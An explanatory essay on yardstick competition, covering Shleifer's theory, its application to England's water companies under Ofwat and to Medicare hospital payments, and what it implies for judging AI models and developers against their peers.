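# Judging AI models and AI companies by comparison with their peers

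## How judging firms by their peers works

Yardstick competition is a form of regulation in which a firm's earnings, or what a regulator allows it to do, depend on the results of comparable firms and not on its own. Regulators use it mostly where customers cannot switch supplier, as with water mains and power lines, or where a public body pays the bill, as with hospitals. Until the 1970s, the "yardstick" was a state-owned firm that competed with private ones and served as their benchmark. *Yardstick competition* (Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard, 2000), a study for the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, traces the present meaning to Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). Shleifer described Medicare's payments to American hospitals as very similar to the scheme he proposed.

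The same method is now also used in artificial intelligence. Outside groups grade AI companies against one another, some companies' safety policies refer to what competitors do, and European Union rules let a developer compare a new model with one already assessed. But economists developed the theory for utilities and employees, and not all of it applies to AI.

### What the overseer does not know

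A regulator who sets the price of water needs to know how cheaply a well-run company could supply it, and the company has a better idea of this than the regulator does. The regulator could avoid the problem by repaying whatever the company spends, but then the company would have no reason to save money. Fixing the price in advance gives the company a reason to save, but the regulator has to guess the right price. If the guess is too high, customers overpay for years, and if it is too low, even a well-run company cannot cover its costs. Other water companies' accounts can help the regulator estimate the price, because companies doing the same job with the same technology can make much the same savings.

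An overseer of AI has to judge both how models behave and how well companies perform on safety. A model's behaviour includes how often it helps with dangerous requests or misleads its user, and anyone with access can put the same questions to several models and count the answers. A company's safety performance includes how hard it tests its models, what it spends on safeguards and whether it keeps to its own policies. Outsiders learn much of this from what the company chooses to publish. In both cases, the overseer doesn't know how well a careful developer could have done.

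The part of yardstick theory about measurement applies to both models and companies. The part about incentives, which includes Shleifer's model, applies only to companies, because models have no earnings to lose.

### Shleifer's pricing rule

Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give the model in its simplest form. Several identical monopolies each serve a separate market. Each can spend money to bring down its unit cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The regulator knows neither the demand curve nor how much spending a given saving takes. It can see only what each firm's unit cost turned out to be and what the firm spent to get there. It then applies two rules:

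- the price firm *i* may charge = the average unit cost of all the other firms
- the payment firm *i* receives = the average spending on cost reduction of all the other firms

Canoy and colleagues describe the result as competition with a "shadow firm", which the regulator assembles from everyone except the firm in question.

Suppose five firms each sell 100 units and start with a unit cost of 10. Reducing unit cost to *c* takes a total outlay of 25(10 − *c*)², so each further reduction is more expensive than the last. Reaching 9 takes 25 in total, reaching 8 takes 100, and reaching 7 takes 225. If four of the firms have cut their unit cost to 8, the fifth may charge 8 a unit and receives a payment of 100, so its income is 900 whatever it does.

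| Unit cost the firm chooses | Running cost | Outlay | Total cost | Profit under the yardstick | Profit if the regulator repays the firm's own costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | −100 | 0 |
| 9 | 900 | 25 | 925 | −25 | 0 |
| 8 | 800 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 700 | 225 | 925 | −25 | 0 |

The firm chooses a cost of 8, the same figure a fully informed regulator would have ordered. Each further unit off the cost saves 100 in running costs and requires an extra outlay of 50(10 − *c*), and these are equal at 8. In the last column, the firm earns nothing whatever cost it chooses, so if it finds economising at all tiresome, it stays at 10, and its customers pay 1,000 for what could have cost 900.

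The scheme works because the firm cannot change its own income. If the other four had stayed at 10, its income would have been 1,000, and it would have made a profit of 100 by cutting its cost to 8. With sales fixed at 100 units, 8 is the best choice whatever the others do. If customers buy less as the price rises, the best choice does depend on the others, but Armstrong and Sappington show that the efficient cost is still the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which identical firms all make the same choice and none would gain by changing its choice alone. The regulator never needs to learn the formula 25(10 − *c*)².

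Leaving the firm's own figures out of the average matters for the same reason. If the regulator averaged all five firms, a firm's income would fall by one fifth of whatever it saved, and idling at 10 would cost it 80 instead of 100. With only two firms, idling would cost it 50.

### Removing shared luck

Shleifer's firms face no uncertainty, whereas real results mix work with luck. The economics of pay had taken up that problem a few years earlier under the name relative performance evaluation, which means judging someone's result against the results of others doing similar work. A simple version is

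result = effort + common factor + private noise

The overseer sees a firm's or model's result and wants to know the effort behind it. A comparator is a firm or model against which the overseer judges another. The common factor is anything that moves all comparators' results together, such as a drought, a jump in wages or a hard test. Private noise affects only one comparator's result.

Suppose that in a group of five firms, the common factor has a variance of 4 and each firm's private noise has a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. One firm's raw result then varies around its effort with a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. Subtracting the average result of the other four cancels the common factor, because it is in both figures. This leaves the firm's effort relative to the others' average effort, plus its own noise (variance 1) and the averaged noise of the other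 four (variance 1/4). The variance falls from 5 to 1.25, which halves the typical error. With a single comparator the variance would be 2, and with a hundred it would be close to 1. It can't fall below 1, because the comparison doesn't remove the firm's own noise.

The subtraction helps only if the results share a common factor. If the common variance is zero, the raw result has a variance of 1, and the subtraction raises it to 1.25 by adding other people's noise. Nalebuff and Stiglitz prove more generally, in *Prizes and incentives*, that if results are independent of one another, the best scheme depends only on each person's own output. When there is a common factor, the group's average carries the information about it. In their classroom example, the average mark in a large class shows how hard the test was, and a teacher who grades by percentile can use one scale for easy and hard tests.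 Bengt Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that "competition per se is worthless", meaning that rivalry adds nothing beyond this information.

In his later Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström sets out the informativeness principle, under which an additional signal is worth using if, and only if, it adds information about what the person did, given the result already in hand. He illustrates it with burglary insurance. A householder can make a break-in less likely but cannot affect how much the burglar takes. The householder should therefore bear a fixed part of the loss and the insurer should pay the rest, because the amount stolen gives no further information about the householder's precautions. Peers' results meet the condition because they are evidence about the common factor, and so about how much of the result was due to effort. A firm's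 raw result already depends on things outside its control, and comparing it with peers' results removes some of them. This answers the complaint that no one should be held responsible for what other people do.

Choosing comparators is then a statistical question. Maskin, Qian and Xu (2000), in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Form*, show that a manager's incentives can be stronger when less noise remains after the comparison. With the variances above, 4 shared and 1 private, comparing a manager with one peer and giving the peer's result the best possible weight reduces the total variance from 5 to 1.8. If 1 were shared and 4 private, the same comparison would reduce it only to 4.8. Maskin and colleagues used this idea to explain why China could rank its provinces against each other, while the Soviet Union, organised into some sixty specialised ministries, seems not to have ranked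 steel against mining. In their data on 520 Chinese state-owned enterprises, performance varied less between regions than between industries, which fits the explanation.

### Relative and absolute standards

Subtracting the peer average removes anything that affects all the models equally, whether it is a hard test or a shared flaw. Suppose five AI models score 62, 61, 60, 59 and 58 out of 100 on a test of refusing dangerous requests. The top model is 2.5 points above the average of the other four, and the bottom one is 2.5 below. If the developers all rely on the same safety technique, and a weakness in it lowers every score by 30 points, the scores become 32, 31, 30, 29 and 28, but those differences stay the same. An overseer who looks only at the differences would miss the shared flaw.

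If the group loses 30 points on average, the cause could be a harsh test, a shared flaw, or five developers who did little work, and the scores alone do not show which. A teacher may reasonably adjust for a test's difficulty, but the 30 lost points are what matters to someone who wants to know whether a model is safe to release.

Holmström similarly warns against completely removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay. The informativeness principle seems to recommend removing it, because executives do not control the price. But he argues that executives whose pay did not depend on the price would make worse investment decisions. The same reasoning applies to a flaw that all AI developers share. Even if no single company caused the flaw, each can look for it, and a company judged only by comparison with the others has little reason to do so.

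A relative standard requires a firm or model to do at least as well as its comparators, while an absolute standard sets a fixed level, whatever others do. Both can create equally strong incentives. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) compared three ways to pay workers who do not mind risk: by output, by a prize for beating a rival, and by a bonus for passing a fixed mark. With the right amounts, all three lead workers to make the same efficient investment in skill. The choice then depends on what is easy to observe. Firms pay salespeople by their sales because these are easy to count. An executive's contribution is hard to measure, and it may be easier to tell which of two executives is better than how good either is. This is the main practical reason to judge AI developers by comparison, and it applies only as long as the overseer needs to know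 how developers rank rather than how good each one is.

Requiring firms to do as well as their peers also has very different effects from rewarding them for doing better. In a contest with a winner's and a loser's prize, Lazear and Rosen find that each contestant invests up to the point where the cost of a little more skill equals the gap between the prizes times the extra chance of winning. This incentive exists at any level of performance. But if there is no prize for winning, safety costs money, and each company only has to match the average of the others, then companies at the same level gain nothing by going higher, and any that drops below fails. They can therefore remain at a high level or a low one, up to the point where passing is no longer worth the expense. Shleifer's firms avoid this problem because a firm can keep the saving if it cuts its costs when others don't. A developer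 that makes its model safer mostly protects other people from harm, so unless someone pays for that, a rule that only requires matching its peers gives it no incentive to do better.

When luck has more influence on a contest's results, effort has less, so the gap between prizes has to grow to motivate the same effort. Nalebuff and Stiglitz find that contests may also lead contestants to abandon their natural caution and adopt riskier, more profitable methods, which would be undesirable in a safety regime. They also find that when there are many contestants, a penalty for coming last motivates more effort than a prize for coming first.

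### What the theory needs

The mechanism needs several comparators, and few industries have many. With only a few, comparisons suffer from the noise already described, and each company can influence the standard used to judge the others. Oxera's *Has yardstick competition had its day?* (2005), an article by an economics consultancy, points out that when one company's figures can shift all the others' targets, companies may have less reason to cut costs and share information about performance. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so each makes up a large part of the yardstick for the others.

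The firms' circumstances must also be alike, or the regulator must be able to adjust for the differences. Suppose one of the five firms in the example has a harder territory, where unit cost starts at 11 and each step down takes the same outlay as elsewhere. The best it can do is a unit cost of 9, at a total cost of 1,000. With an income of 900 it loses 100, the same as an idle firm in easy territory. If the regulator can see that the territory is harder, it can allow a price of 9, which removes the loss. Shleifer's scheme extends to observable differences like this one. In practice, firms dispute the adjustment. Canoy and colleagues describe two common statistical methods for estimating how efficient a firm could be, one of which explicitly allows for luck, and note that the two are likely to give different answers. A firm that does badly under one can appeal to the other. Even so, Canoy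 and colleagues quote Shleifer's judgement that a poorly adjusted yardstick would probably still work better than repaying firms' costs.

Judging firms by their peers also requires honest data. But if the figures cover only part of what matters, a firm can game them even when they are honest, by improving the measured result without improving what it is supposed to measure. A utility under pressure to cut costs, for example, can let its service decline, which Canoy and colleagues call quality shaving. If someone can verify quality at a reasonable cost, the regulator can reward it too. If no one can, Canoy and colleagues follow the economists Laffont and Tirole in recommending weaker incentives the more quality matters. They extend this advice to high-risk sectors and nuclear power. The same caution seems to apply to advanced AI, because much of what makes a model dangerous is hard to test.

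The firms must also not collude, meaning coordinate openly or tacitly to make the comparison easier for all of them. If all five firms stay at a cost of 10, the yardstick price is 10 and no firm loses money. Shleifer recognised this weakness, but his scheme offers some defence, since a firm that cuts its cost to 8 while the others stay at 10 earns 100.

Sharing useful knowledge can cause a similar problem without any bad intent. Suppose rivals can copy a firm's methods, so each saving it makes also lowers every rival's unit cost by half as much. Each unit the firm cuts from its own cost now saves it 100 but also lowers the price it may charge, which loses it 50. The firm does best to stop at 9, even though its work is now more valuable to the industry than before. Armstrong and Sappington give this as one of two reasons why yardsticks can discourage innovation. A safety technique that a company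 publishes for competitors to use fits this description well. Holmström adds that comparing people who work together harms cooperation between them.

The other reason is that regulators do not always keep their word. The incentive in the example is the loss of 100 that an idle firm suffers. If the regulator covers that loss to keep the water running, it has in effect repaid the idle firm's own costs, and the other firms will notice. So the regulator has to be willing to let a lagging firm fail. Le Lannier (2009), in *Contractual Design and Renegotiation*, observes that theoretical models of yardstick competition assume the regulator will hold firm, while in reality regulators and firms sometimes renegotiate.

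A regulator can also break its word to firms that perform well. Once the firms have spent 100 each and reached a cost of 8, it could allow a price of 8 and withhold the payment. Customers would gain, but every firm would lose 100 and none would invest the next time. Sobel (1999), in *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition*, argues that comparison can add to this danger, because a better-informed regulator can take more, and firms that expect this may not make the investment that efficient operation requires. He shows that it can therefore be best to limit what the regulator knows. He also finds that yardsticks do not benefit a regulator that can hand out money without cost and does not mind whether firms or customers end up with it.

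Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003), in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, reach a more hopeful result for a different situation, in which firms do not invest but know their own costs and may lie about them. The regulator checks each claim of high costs against what the other firm reports. Suppose the other firm's costs are high four times in five when the first firm's are high, but only one time in five when the first firm's are low. A firm that claims high costs gets a bonus of 1 if the other firm also reports high costs and pays a penalty of 4 if it does not. An honest high-cost firm then breaks even on average, while a low-cost firm that lies loses 3 on average. By raising the bonus and penalty at the start, the regulator can cancel whatever a liar hoped to gain in later years, so it no longer matters that the regulator cannot make long-term promises. However, the penalty grows with the number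 of years at stake, and if there is a limit to what the regulator can make a firm pay, one-year contracts no longer suffice. The result also does not solve Sobel's problem, as Faure-Grimaud and Reiche acknowledge, because it does not cover firms that must first decide whether to invest.

Many comparisons have no financial stakes. Someone publishes a ranking and hopes that the firms at the bottom will be ashamed of it. Canoy and colleagues call this regulation by embarrassment, and count it as only the first half of yardstick competition. It is cheaper to run than the full version and needs less conclusive evidence, since nobody has to defend a price in court. How well it works depends on how much managers, staff or customers care about the ranking. Canoy and colleagues think that attaching money to the results could make things worse where staff already want to do good work.

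### Average, median or best performer

Shleifer's rule uses the average, but a regulator could hold firms to the median or to the best performer, which economists call the frontier. The choice matters most when the results are uneven. If five firms report unit costs of 6, 8, 8, 9 and 14, the average of all five is 9, the median is 8 and the best is 6.

If the last firm exaggerates its cost and reports 24, the average rises to 11, but the median and the best performer's cost don't change. The median is hard for any one firm to move, which is its main advantage when the data are doubtful, but a majority can move it easily. If the three middle firms let their costs drift up to 12, the median rises to 12 and the average to 11.2, while the best performer's cost stays at 6. A frontier yardstick needs only one good firm to show that the others could do better, so a cartel has to win over that firm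 to succeed.

The weakness of the frontier is that the best result may partly reflect luck. If five equally efficient firms report costs that differ only through normally distributed random noise, the lowest reported cost will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations below the true figure. With twenty firms, the gap is about 1.87. Adding firms makes the average more reliable, but it also makes the lowest reported cost understate the true cost by more. Oxera warns that a regulator who reads natural variation in costs as inefficiency will set price caps that companies cannot meet, and that this risk grows as real differences between companies shrink. It adds that any credible and achievable target should be enough, since a firm that beats the target keeps a share of what it saves.

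There is still a theoretical case for frontier benchmarks. Bogetoft (1997), in *DEA-based yardstick competition*, shows that reimbursing firms according to best-practice costs can be the best available scheme when firms know the technology better than the regulator and nobody can verify their efforts to save. British regulators kept using frontier benchmarks despite two decades of objections from the companies. Oxera suggests this was partly because newly privatised utilities were still wasteful enough to make large price cuts possible.

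## Water companies in England and Wales

In 1989 the British government sold the ten public water authorities of England and Wales to private investors. Each of the new companies supplied water and treated sewage across a region, alongside 29 smaller private companies that supplied only water. Households still cannot choose between them. Ofwat, the economic regulator created at the time, limits what each company can charge, mainly by comparing the companies with one another.

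Ofwat reviews prices every five years. Sir Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, recently led a government review of the industry. The resulting report, the Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025), traces Ofwat's method to a price cap that the economist Stephen Littlechild devised for British Telecom in 1983. A company under a cap keeps some of what it saves until the next review. Ofwat needs to compare companies to decide how high to set the cap.

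### How Ofwat sets a budget

Ofwat divides spending into base spending, which keeps the existing service going, and enhancement spending, which pays for something new, such as a reservoir or better sewage treatment. Comparison matters most for base spending.

Each company first reports its costs, its service and facts about its area, such as the number of homes. For the 2024 review, known as PR24, Ofwat let each water and sewerage company submit up to 80 documents with its business plan. Water UK, the companies' trade body, estimated that taking part cost the industry £250 million.

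Ofwat then fits statistical models to several years of this data. Ofwat's *Econometric base cost models for PR24* (2023) contains separate models for water supply, sewage, sludge treatment, and billing and customer service. Ofwat uses each model to estimate how much costs usually rise with particular features of an area, and so to predict what a company of average efficiency would spend there.

Companies argue about which features Ofwat's cost models should include. Hilly areas, for example, need more pumping, which takes energy. At the 2019 review, Ofwat measured this by counting booster pumping stations per length of pipe. Thames Water's *Response to Econometric Base Cost Models for PR24 Consultation* (2023) argued for average pumping head instead, which measures how hard the pumps have to push and which a company can do little to change. A company gains financially whenever Ofwat adopts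 a measure that explains its high costs.

Ofwat then chooses a benchmark. In its draft decisions for PR24, it used the upper quartile, the level that the best quarter of companies reach, according to Oxera's *Base cost modelling at PR24* (2024), a study for Yorkshire Water. For enhancement spending, Ofwat used the median, a more lenient benchmark, according to its *PR24 redeterminations* (2025), a reply to companies that appealed.

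Suppose five companies report their costs and, according to the model, a typical company spends £80 a year per home, plus £1 per home for every metre its pumps have to lift the water.

| Company | Homes | Pumping height | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Actual ÷ predicted | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0m | 40 m | £120m | £108m | 0.90 | £114m |
| B | 1.0m | 120 m | £200m | £190m | 0.95 | £190m |
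| C | 2.0m | 20 m | £200m | £200m | 1.00 | £190m |
| D | 0.5m | 80 m | £80m | £84m | 1.05 | £76m |
| E | 1.0m | 70 m | £150m | £165m | 1.10 | £142.5m |

B spends £190 per home, more than any other company, and C spends only £100. But B is more efficient than C once the model adjusts for B's hilly area. With five companies, the upper quartile is the second-best ratio, B's 0.95, so Ofwat allows every company 95% of its predicted cost. A already spends £6 million less than its allowance and gains from the difference. E must cut its spending by £22.5 million to stay within its allowance. In practice, customers share part of any saving or overspend, and Ofwat also adds a return for investors and a charge for assets wearing out when setting the revenue a company may collect.

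Unlike Shleifer's pricing rule, this method includes each company's own costs in the calculation, so a rise in E's costs also raises E's allowance a little. Wessex Water's *Econometric base cost models for PR24 Consultation Response* (2023) urged Ofwat to check how much the results change when it drops a company or a year from the data.

Ofwat also lets companies claim extra money for circumstances that its models do not cover, and it assesses some base costs outside the models. According to the Independent Water Commission, successful claims came to about 6.5% of base spending in 2024, up from less than 1% in 2019, and costs assessed outside the models rose from 10% to over 14%. By 2024, about a fifth of base spending depended on something other than the main comparison.

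Since 2014, Ofwat has attached rewards and penalties to results such as leakage, to discourage companies from meeting their budgets by letting service decline. At first companies mostly had their own targets, but Ofwat now holds them to a broader set of common ones. In the first four years after the 2019 review, penalties at four companies wiped out the entire return Ofwat had allowed their shareholders. In 2024 Ofwat added a rule that returns money to customers if a company doesn't deliver a project it received funds for, though the rule covers only about 38% of total spending.

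### Keeping enough companies to compare

Mergers have removed more than half of the original 39 companies. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which rules on British mergers, counted 18 regional monopolies in 2015, and Ofwat set price limits for 16 companies in 2024. Only nine large companies handle sewage in England.

Ordinary merger law protects customers' choice between rival suppliers. Two water companies with separate regions are not rivals, so a merger between them would raise few concerns under ordinary law. England and Wales therefore have a special merger regime based on whether losing a company would harm Ofwat's ability to make comparisons. In 1996 the government blocked competing bids for South West Water from Severn Trent and Wessex Water, largely to preserve those comparisons.

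The merger procedure used to be stricter. *Duty of CMA to refer mergers of relevant undertakers*, a set of official notes on the law, describes a duty to send a merger to an in-depth investigation if either company had a turnover of £10 million or more. Critics complained that such a low threshold discouraged mergers that might have benefited customers. Since December 2015, the CMA has been able to clear a merger after an initial review. Oxera's *Water company mergers* (2018) explains that the CMA can do this if the merger is unlikely to damage the comparison between companies, or if the benefits to customers outweigh the damage. The merging companies can also offer binding commitments that repair the damage.

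Ofwat gives the CMA an opinion on each merger case, using criteria that it has to publish in advance, as Oxera's *Water mergers* describes. Besides setting price limits, Ofwat uses comparisons to set service standards, monitor companies, enforce the rules and spread good practice, according to the CMA's *Decision to refer* (2022) on Pennon's purchase of Bristol Water. The CMA let the merger stand after Pennon, which owns South West Water, gave commitments to protect Ofwat's ability to compare companies.

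With only 16 companies, a statistical model cannot adjust for many features, because each one requires more data. More years of figures from the same companies help less than new companies would, because a company's circumstances change little from year to year. Having fewer companies should hardly matter when one company is simply compared with the average of the rest. By the earlier formula for shared luck, with a private variance of 1, that comparison leaves a variance of 1.03 when there are 39 companies and 1.07 when there are 16.

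Losing a good performer can also make the benchmark less demanding. Suppose A buys B in the example above. The merged company's ratio would be 0.93, and with only four companies left, the usual upper-quartile formula would give a benchmark of about 0.98 instead of 0.95. Customers of C, D and E would pay for allowances about 3% higher, although no company had become less efficient.

A handful of developers make the most capable AI models, so their number is closer to the five companies in the table than to the 39 in 1989. No special merger regime keeps enough of them separate for comparison.

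### Companies that reported false figures

Ofwat's calculations depend on figures the companies supply, and some of those figures have been false. In 2008 Ofwat fined Severn Trent £35.8 million, mostly for deliberately misreporting data about its customer service. The case began when an employee reported his suspicions. In the same year a criminal court fined the company £2 million for giving Ofwat false figures on leakage.

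Southern Water was penalised twice for misreporting its performance. In a case announced in 2007, Ofwat fined the company £20.3 million for misreporting customer service data and for poor service. In 2019 Southern agreed to pay £126 million, of which £123 million went back to customers, for failures at its sewage works and for misreporting their performance between 2010 and 2017. Staff had arranged for tankers to take sewage away from some works so that nothing was flowing out when a sample was due, which meant no sample could be taken and the works could not fail the test. In 2021 a court fined Southern a further £90 million for nearly 7,000 illegal discharges of sewage between 2010 and 2015.

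A company that exaggerates the quality of its service avoids penalties and makes honest companies look worse. Comparing its figures with other companies' won't necessarily reveal the lie, because a falsely good result looks much like a real one.

Companies also test the outflow from their own sewage works. In *A New Vision for Water* (2026), its plan for reform, the environment department (Defra) promises a more open monitoring system, so that companies are no longer "marking their own homework". In November 2026 the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, which oversees Defra, was still asking for better verification of company data (*Reforming the water sector*, 2026).

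### Failures across the whole industry

Many British sewers carry rainwater as well as sewage. When heavy rain fills them, storm overflows release the mixture into rivers and the sea to stop it backing up into homes. In 2024 companies' overflows in England spilled for a record 3.61 million hours, according to Defra, and serious pollution incidents rose 60% from 2023. The record partly reflects wet weather and better measurement, since monitors covered every overflow only from the end of 2023. But by July 2024 Ofwat had opened enforcement cases against all 11 sewerage companies in England and Wales. In May 2025 it fined Thames Water £122.7 million, £104.5 million of it for failures in handling sewage.

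A ranking always has a company at the top, however badly the industry does. Data from monitors on the pipes, checked against the permits that set out when a company may discharge sewage, showed that companies throughout the industry might be breaking the law.

The Environment Agency, which regulates pollution, gives each of the nine large English companies up to four stars a year. A press release from an opposition party, the Liberal Democrats' *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*, lists the ratings for 2025:

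| Stars | Companies |
|---|---|
| 4 | Severn Trent |
| 3 | none |
| 2 | Anglian, Northumbrian, United Utilities, Wessex |
| 1 | Southern, South West, Thames, Yorkshire |

The total was 16 stars out of 36, the lowest since the ratings began in 2011. The agency does not hand out a fixed number of stars, so the total can fall when many companies do badly at once. But the total is an imperfect guide to long-term change, because the agency tightened its criteria for 2021 to 2025. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee noted that companies' compliance with a range of the agency's criteria improved between 2011 and 2024.

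Under-investment is harder to see, and Ofwat's method can make it worse. Suppose all five companies in the earlier example spend a fifth less than their pipes need. The model is fitted to those costs, so its predictions also fall by a fifth, and the companies look as efficient as before. B's 0.95 is still the benchmark, but every allowance is now a fifth too low, which leaves the companies too little to catch up on repairs.

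There are signs that something like this happened. In 2008 Ofwat required companies to work out what it would cost to replace all their assets. It expected the results to lower the yearly charge for wear, but they implied a large increase that would have raised bills significantly. Ofwat was not satisfied with the companies' evidence. It adjusted the charge for some companies but did not raise it across the industry, and it has never repeated the full exercise.

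When Scotland began basing funding on the cost of replacing assets, it found that planned investment had met only 40% of the need. The Scottish regulator also compares its one public supplier, Scottish Water, with companies in England and Wales, but it took a valuation of the assets to reveal the gap. Neither the Scottish figure nor the age of the pipes shows how large the gap is in England and Wales. About 60% of the pipes date from before 1981, but an old pipe may still be sound.

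The Independent Water Commission also heard that Ofwat discouraged companies from asking for what they needed. Ofwat rewarded plans that came close to its own view of costs and penalised those that did not. Thames Water had the worst asset health in the industry by Ofwat's own measures, and at the 2024 review it asked for more money to maintain its assets. But Ofwat judged the evidence insufficient and the plan inadequate, and cut Thames's allowed return by £141 million. Thames can earn the money back if it improves.

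### Ofwat's defence

Ofwat denies that it underfunded the industry to keep bills low. It told Parliament in 2022 that it had rejected no schemes on grounds of affordability at the 2019 review. In its view, a financially sound company can borrow or raise money from shareholders if its yearly income doesn't cover maintenance. Ofwat added a forward-looking element to its maintenance allowances in 2024 and has begun to monitor companies' finances and assets more closely.

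It also defends its use of past costs, arguing that they are often more reliable than forecasts because they record what companies have spent. This is a good answer to a company that exaggerates its future needs, but it works less well when the whole industry's past spending was too low.

In 2024 companies asked for £112 billion and Ofwat allowed £104 billion, 71% more than at the previous review, according to The UK Water Report's *Initial summary of key points from the PR24 Final Determinations* (2024). A company that expects a cut has reason to ask for too much, so the £8 billion difference does not measure waste. Ofwat calculated that the gap between request and allowance for the five companies that appealed ranged from 2% at Anglian to 17% at Wessex. The five then increased their requests by more than £1 billion.

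Appeals go to the CMA, which has to set the whole price limit again. The CMA's *Base Costs Modelling Working Paper* records the companies' objections to the choice of cost features, the accuracy of the predictions and the use of the upper quartile. The CMA reworked parts of the analysis but kept statistical cost benchmarks in its *Final decision volume 6*, from March 2026.

Some evidence suggests that regulation made companies more efficient. Frontier Economics, a consultancy working for Water UK, estimated in 2017 that the industry's productivity had grown by about 2.1% a year since 1994, after allowing for better quality. The estimate comes from the industry's side and does not separate the effect of comparison from those of private ownership and new technology. Earlier research by the economists David Saal and David Parker comes closer to isolating that effect. It found little sign that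 privatisation by itself had slowed the growth of costs, but some evidence that the tougher price limits of 1995 had. Bathing water has also improved since 1989. These findings do not rule out under-investment, because a company that neglects maintenance can look efficient for years.

### The Cunliffe review

The Independent Water Commission published its findings on 21 July 2025. It accepted that Ofwat needs objective, industry-wide benchmarks to stop monopolies from abusing their power. But it concluded that Ofwat had relied on them too heavily and made them too elaborate, with poor results for customers, investors and the environment. It found that Ofwat had paid too little attention to how companies built infrastructure, managed their finances and looked after their assets. It also put some of the blame on governments, which until recently had encouraged Ofwat to scale back its oversight.

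Companies complained to the Commission of a "doom loop", in which a company that performs badly has less money to improve and falls further behind. It pays penalties, and its allowance is based on better companies' costs. An upper-quartile benchmark also classes most companies as inadequate however well they perform, because about three quarters of them must fall short of it.

These complaints come largely from companies that would gain from softer targets. Severn Trent earned four stars under the same system that left four other companies with one, so the system does not prevent good performance, but this does not show that a company already in trouble can recover. Yardstick theory relies on the threat that the regulator will let such a company fail. Thames Water, which has debts of about £20 billion, has been testing that threat. The government can ask a court to put a failing water company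 into special administration, where an administrator runs the service while restructuring or selling the company. In January 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government would do this if Thames became insolvent. As of early December, the government had not done so.

The Commission's main alternative to relying heavily on benchmarks was supervision. A team would get to know each company, including its engineering and finances, and step in early when it saw trouble. In price reviews, the regulator would give "broadly equal weight" to the teams' findings and the statistical models. The Commission proposed replacing Ofwat with a single regulator that would also take over drinking water inspection and water pollution regulation.

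Supervisors can look for neglect that a comparison misses by asking about the condition of a company's pipes. But they get much of their information from the company, and yardstick competition was supposed to reduce that reliance. They may also grow too sympathetic to the people they supervise, which economists call regulatory capture. The Commission wanted the regulator to publish its approach and check that its teams apply it consistently. It also wanted licences to require companies to deal openly with the regulator.

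Gill and Haile of the Institute for Government, a think tank, described the Commission's report as probably the last chance to avoid nationalisation. In *Water after the Cunliffe Commission*, the economist Helm saw merits and drawbacks in each of the main proposals, but thought that none seriously addressed public trust or explained how investors would get more money at lower risk.

### Reform up to December 2026

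In its White Paper of January 2026, the government accepted much of the Commission's argument. Defra criticised the current model as "one-size-fits-all" and too reliant on industry-wide benchmarking, which can fail to account for a company's particular history, assets and geography. It plans to abolish Ofwat, combine the water functions of four regulators in one body and give each company its own supervisory team. Companies that perform poorly would enter an improvement regime that offers help as well as punishment. Benchmarking would remain "an important tool" against the abuse of monopoly power.

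The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee gave the single regulator tentative support in November 2026, but it was particularly worried about regulatory capture. It asked for strict recruitment rules, audits by Defra and full transparency about the regulator's decisions. In its press summary, *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026), the committee also warned of a "revolving door" of staff between the regulator and the companies.

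Most of the reform needs a new law. Business Quarter's *Water Bill widens state ownership options* (2026) reported in September that the planned Water Bill would also lift old limits, all below 3%, on government shareholdings in the large companies. In November the water minister told Parliament that local leaders would set up eight councils to shape water planning in their regions (Hardy, 2026, *Regional water councils*). The Liberal Democrats dismissed the councils as powerless and on 2 December introduced their own bill, which would replace Ofwat and make companies report the volume of sewage they discharge as well as the number of hours they discharge it. The government had promised its own bill by the end of 2026 but had not yet published it. Ofwat keeps its powers until Parliament passes a new law, and the price limits from the 2024 review run until 2030.

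## Hospitals paid and rated by comparison

Ofwat has only 16 companies to compare. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, compares thousands of hospitals, so no single hospital can move the average much and a cartel would be very hard to organise. But some hospitals treat much sicker patients than others, so a fair comparison has to adjust for that, and hospitals and surgeons soon learned to exploit the adjustment.

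### A fixed price for each diagnosis

Until 1983 Medicare repaid hospitals for whatever they reasonably spent. It then switched to the Prospective Payment System, which pays a fixed amount per admission. Shleifer likened this system to his own scheme.

The hospital records the patient's main diagnosis, any procedures and any complications. These details place the admission in one of several hundred diagnosis-related groups, and each group has a weight:

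- weight = average national cost of an admission in the group ÷ average national cost of all admissions
- payment = base rate × weight

Medicare recalculates the weights every year. In 1990 they ranged from 0.12 for false labour to 13.46 for some patients who needed a surgical opening in the windpipe (Dafny and Dranove, 2006, *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*). Medicare also adjusts the payment for local wages and adds money for extraordinarily expensive stays, according to *Hospital acute inpatient services payment system* (2024), a guide from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

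WHA's *Inpatient PPS Rule Brief FFY 2026 Proposed Rule* lists a base rate of $6,624 for the 2025 fiscal year. At a rounded rate of $6,600, two hospitals that each treat a patient in a group with a weight of 1.5 would receive $9,900 each.

| | Cost of the stay | Payment | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | $9,000 | $9,900 | +$900 |
| Hospital B | $11,000 | $9,900 | −$1,100 |
| Hospital B, if it records a complication that raises the weight to 2.0 | $11,000 | $13,200 | +$2,200 |

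Under the old system, Medicare would have paid A $9,000 and B $11,000, and neither would have gained by cutting costs. Now A keeps $900, and B must cut costs or lose money on every such patient.

The yearly comparison sets only the relative prices of different treatments. If every hospital cut the cost of every treatment by 10%, these relative prices would stay the same. Taxpayers would benefit only if Congress approved a smaller yearly increase in the base rate.

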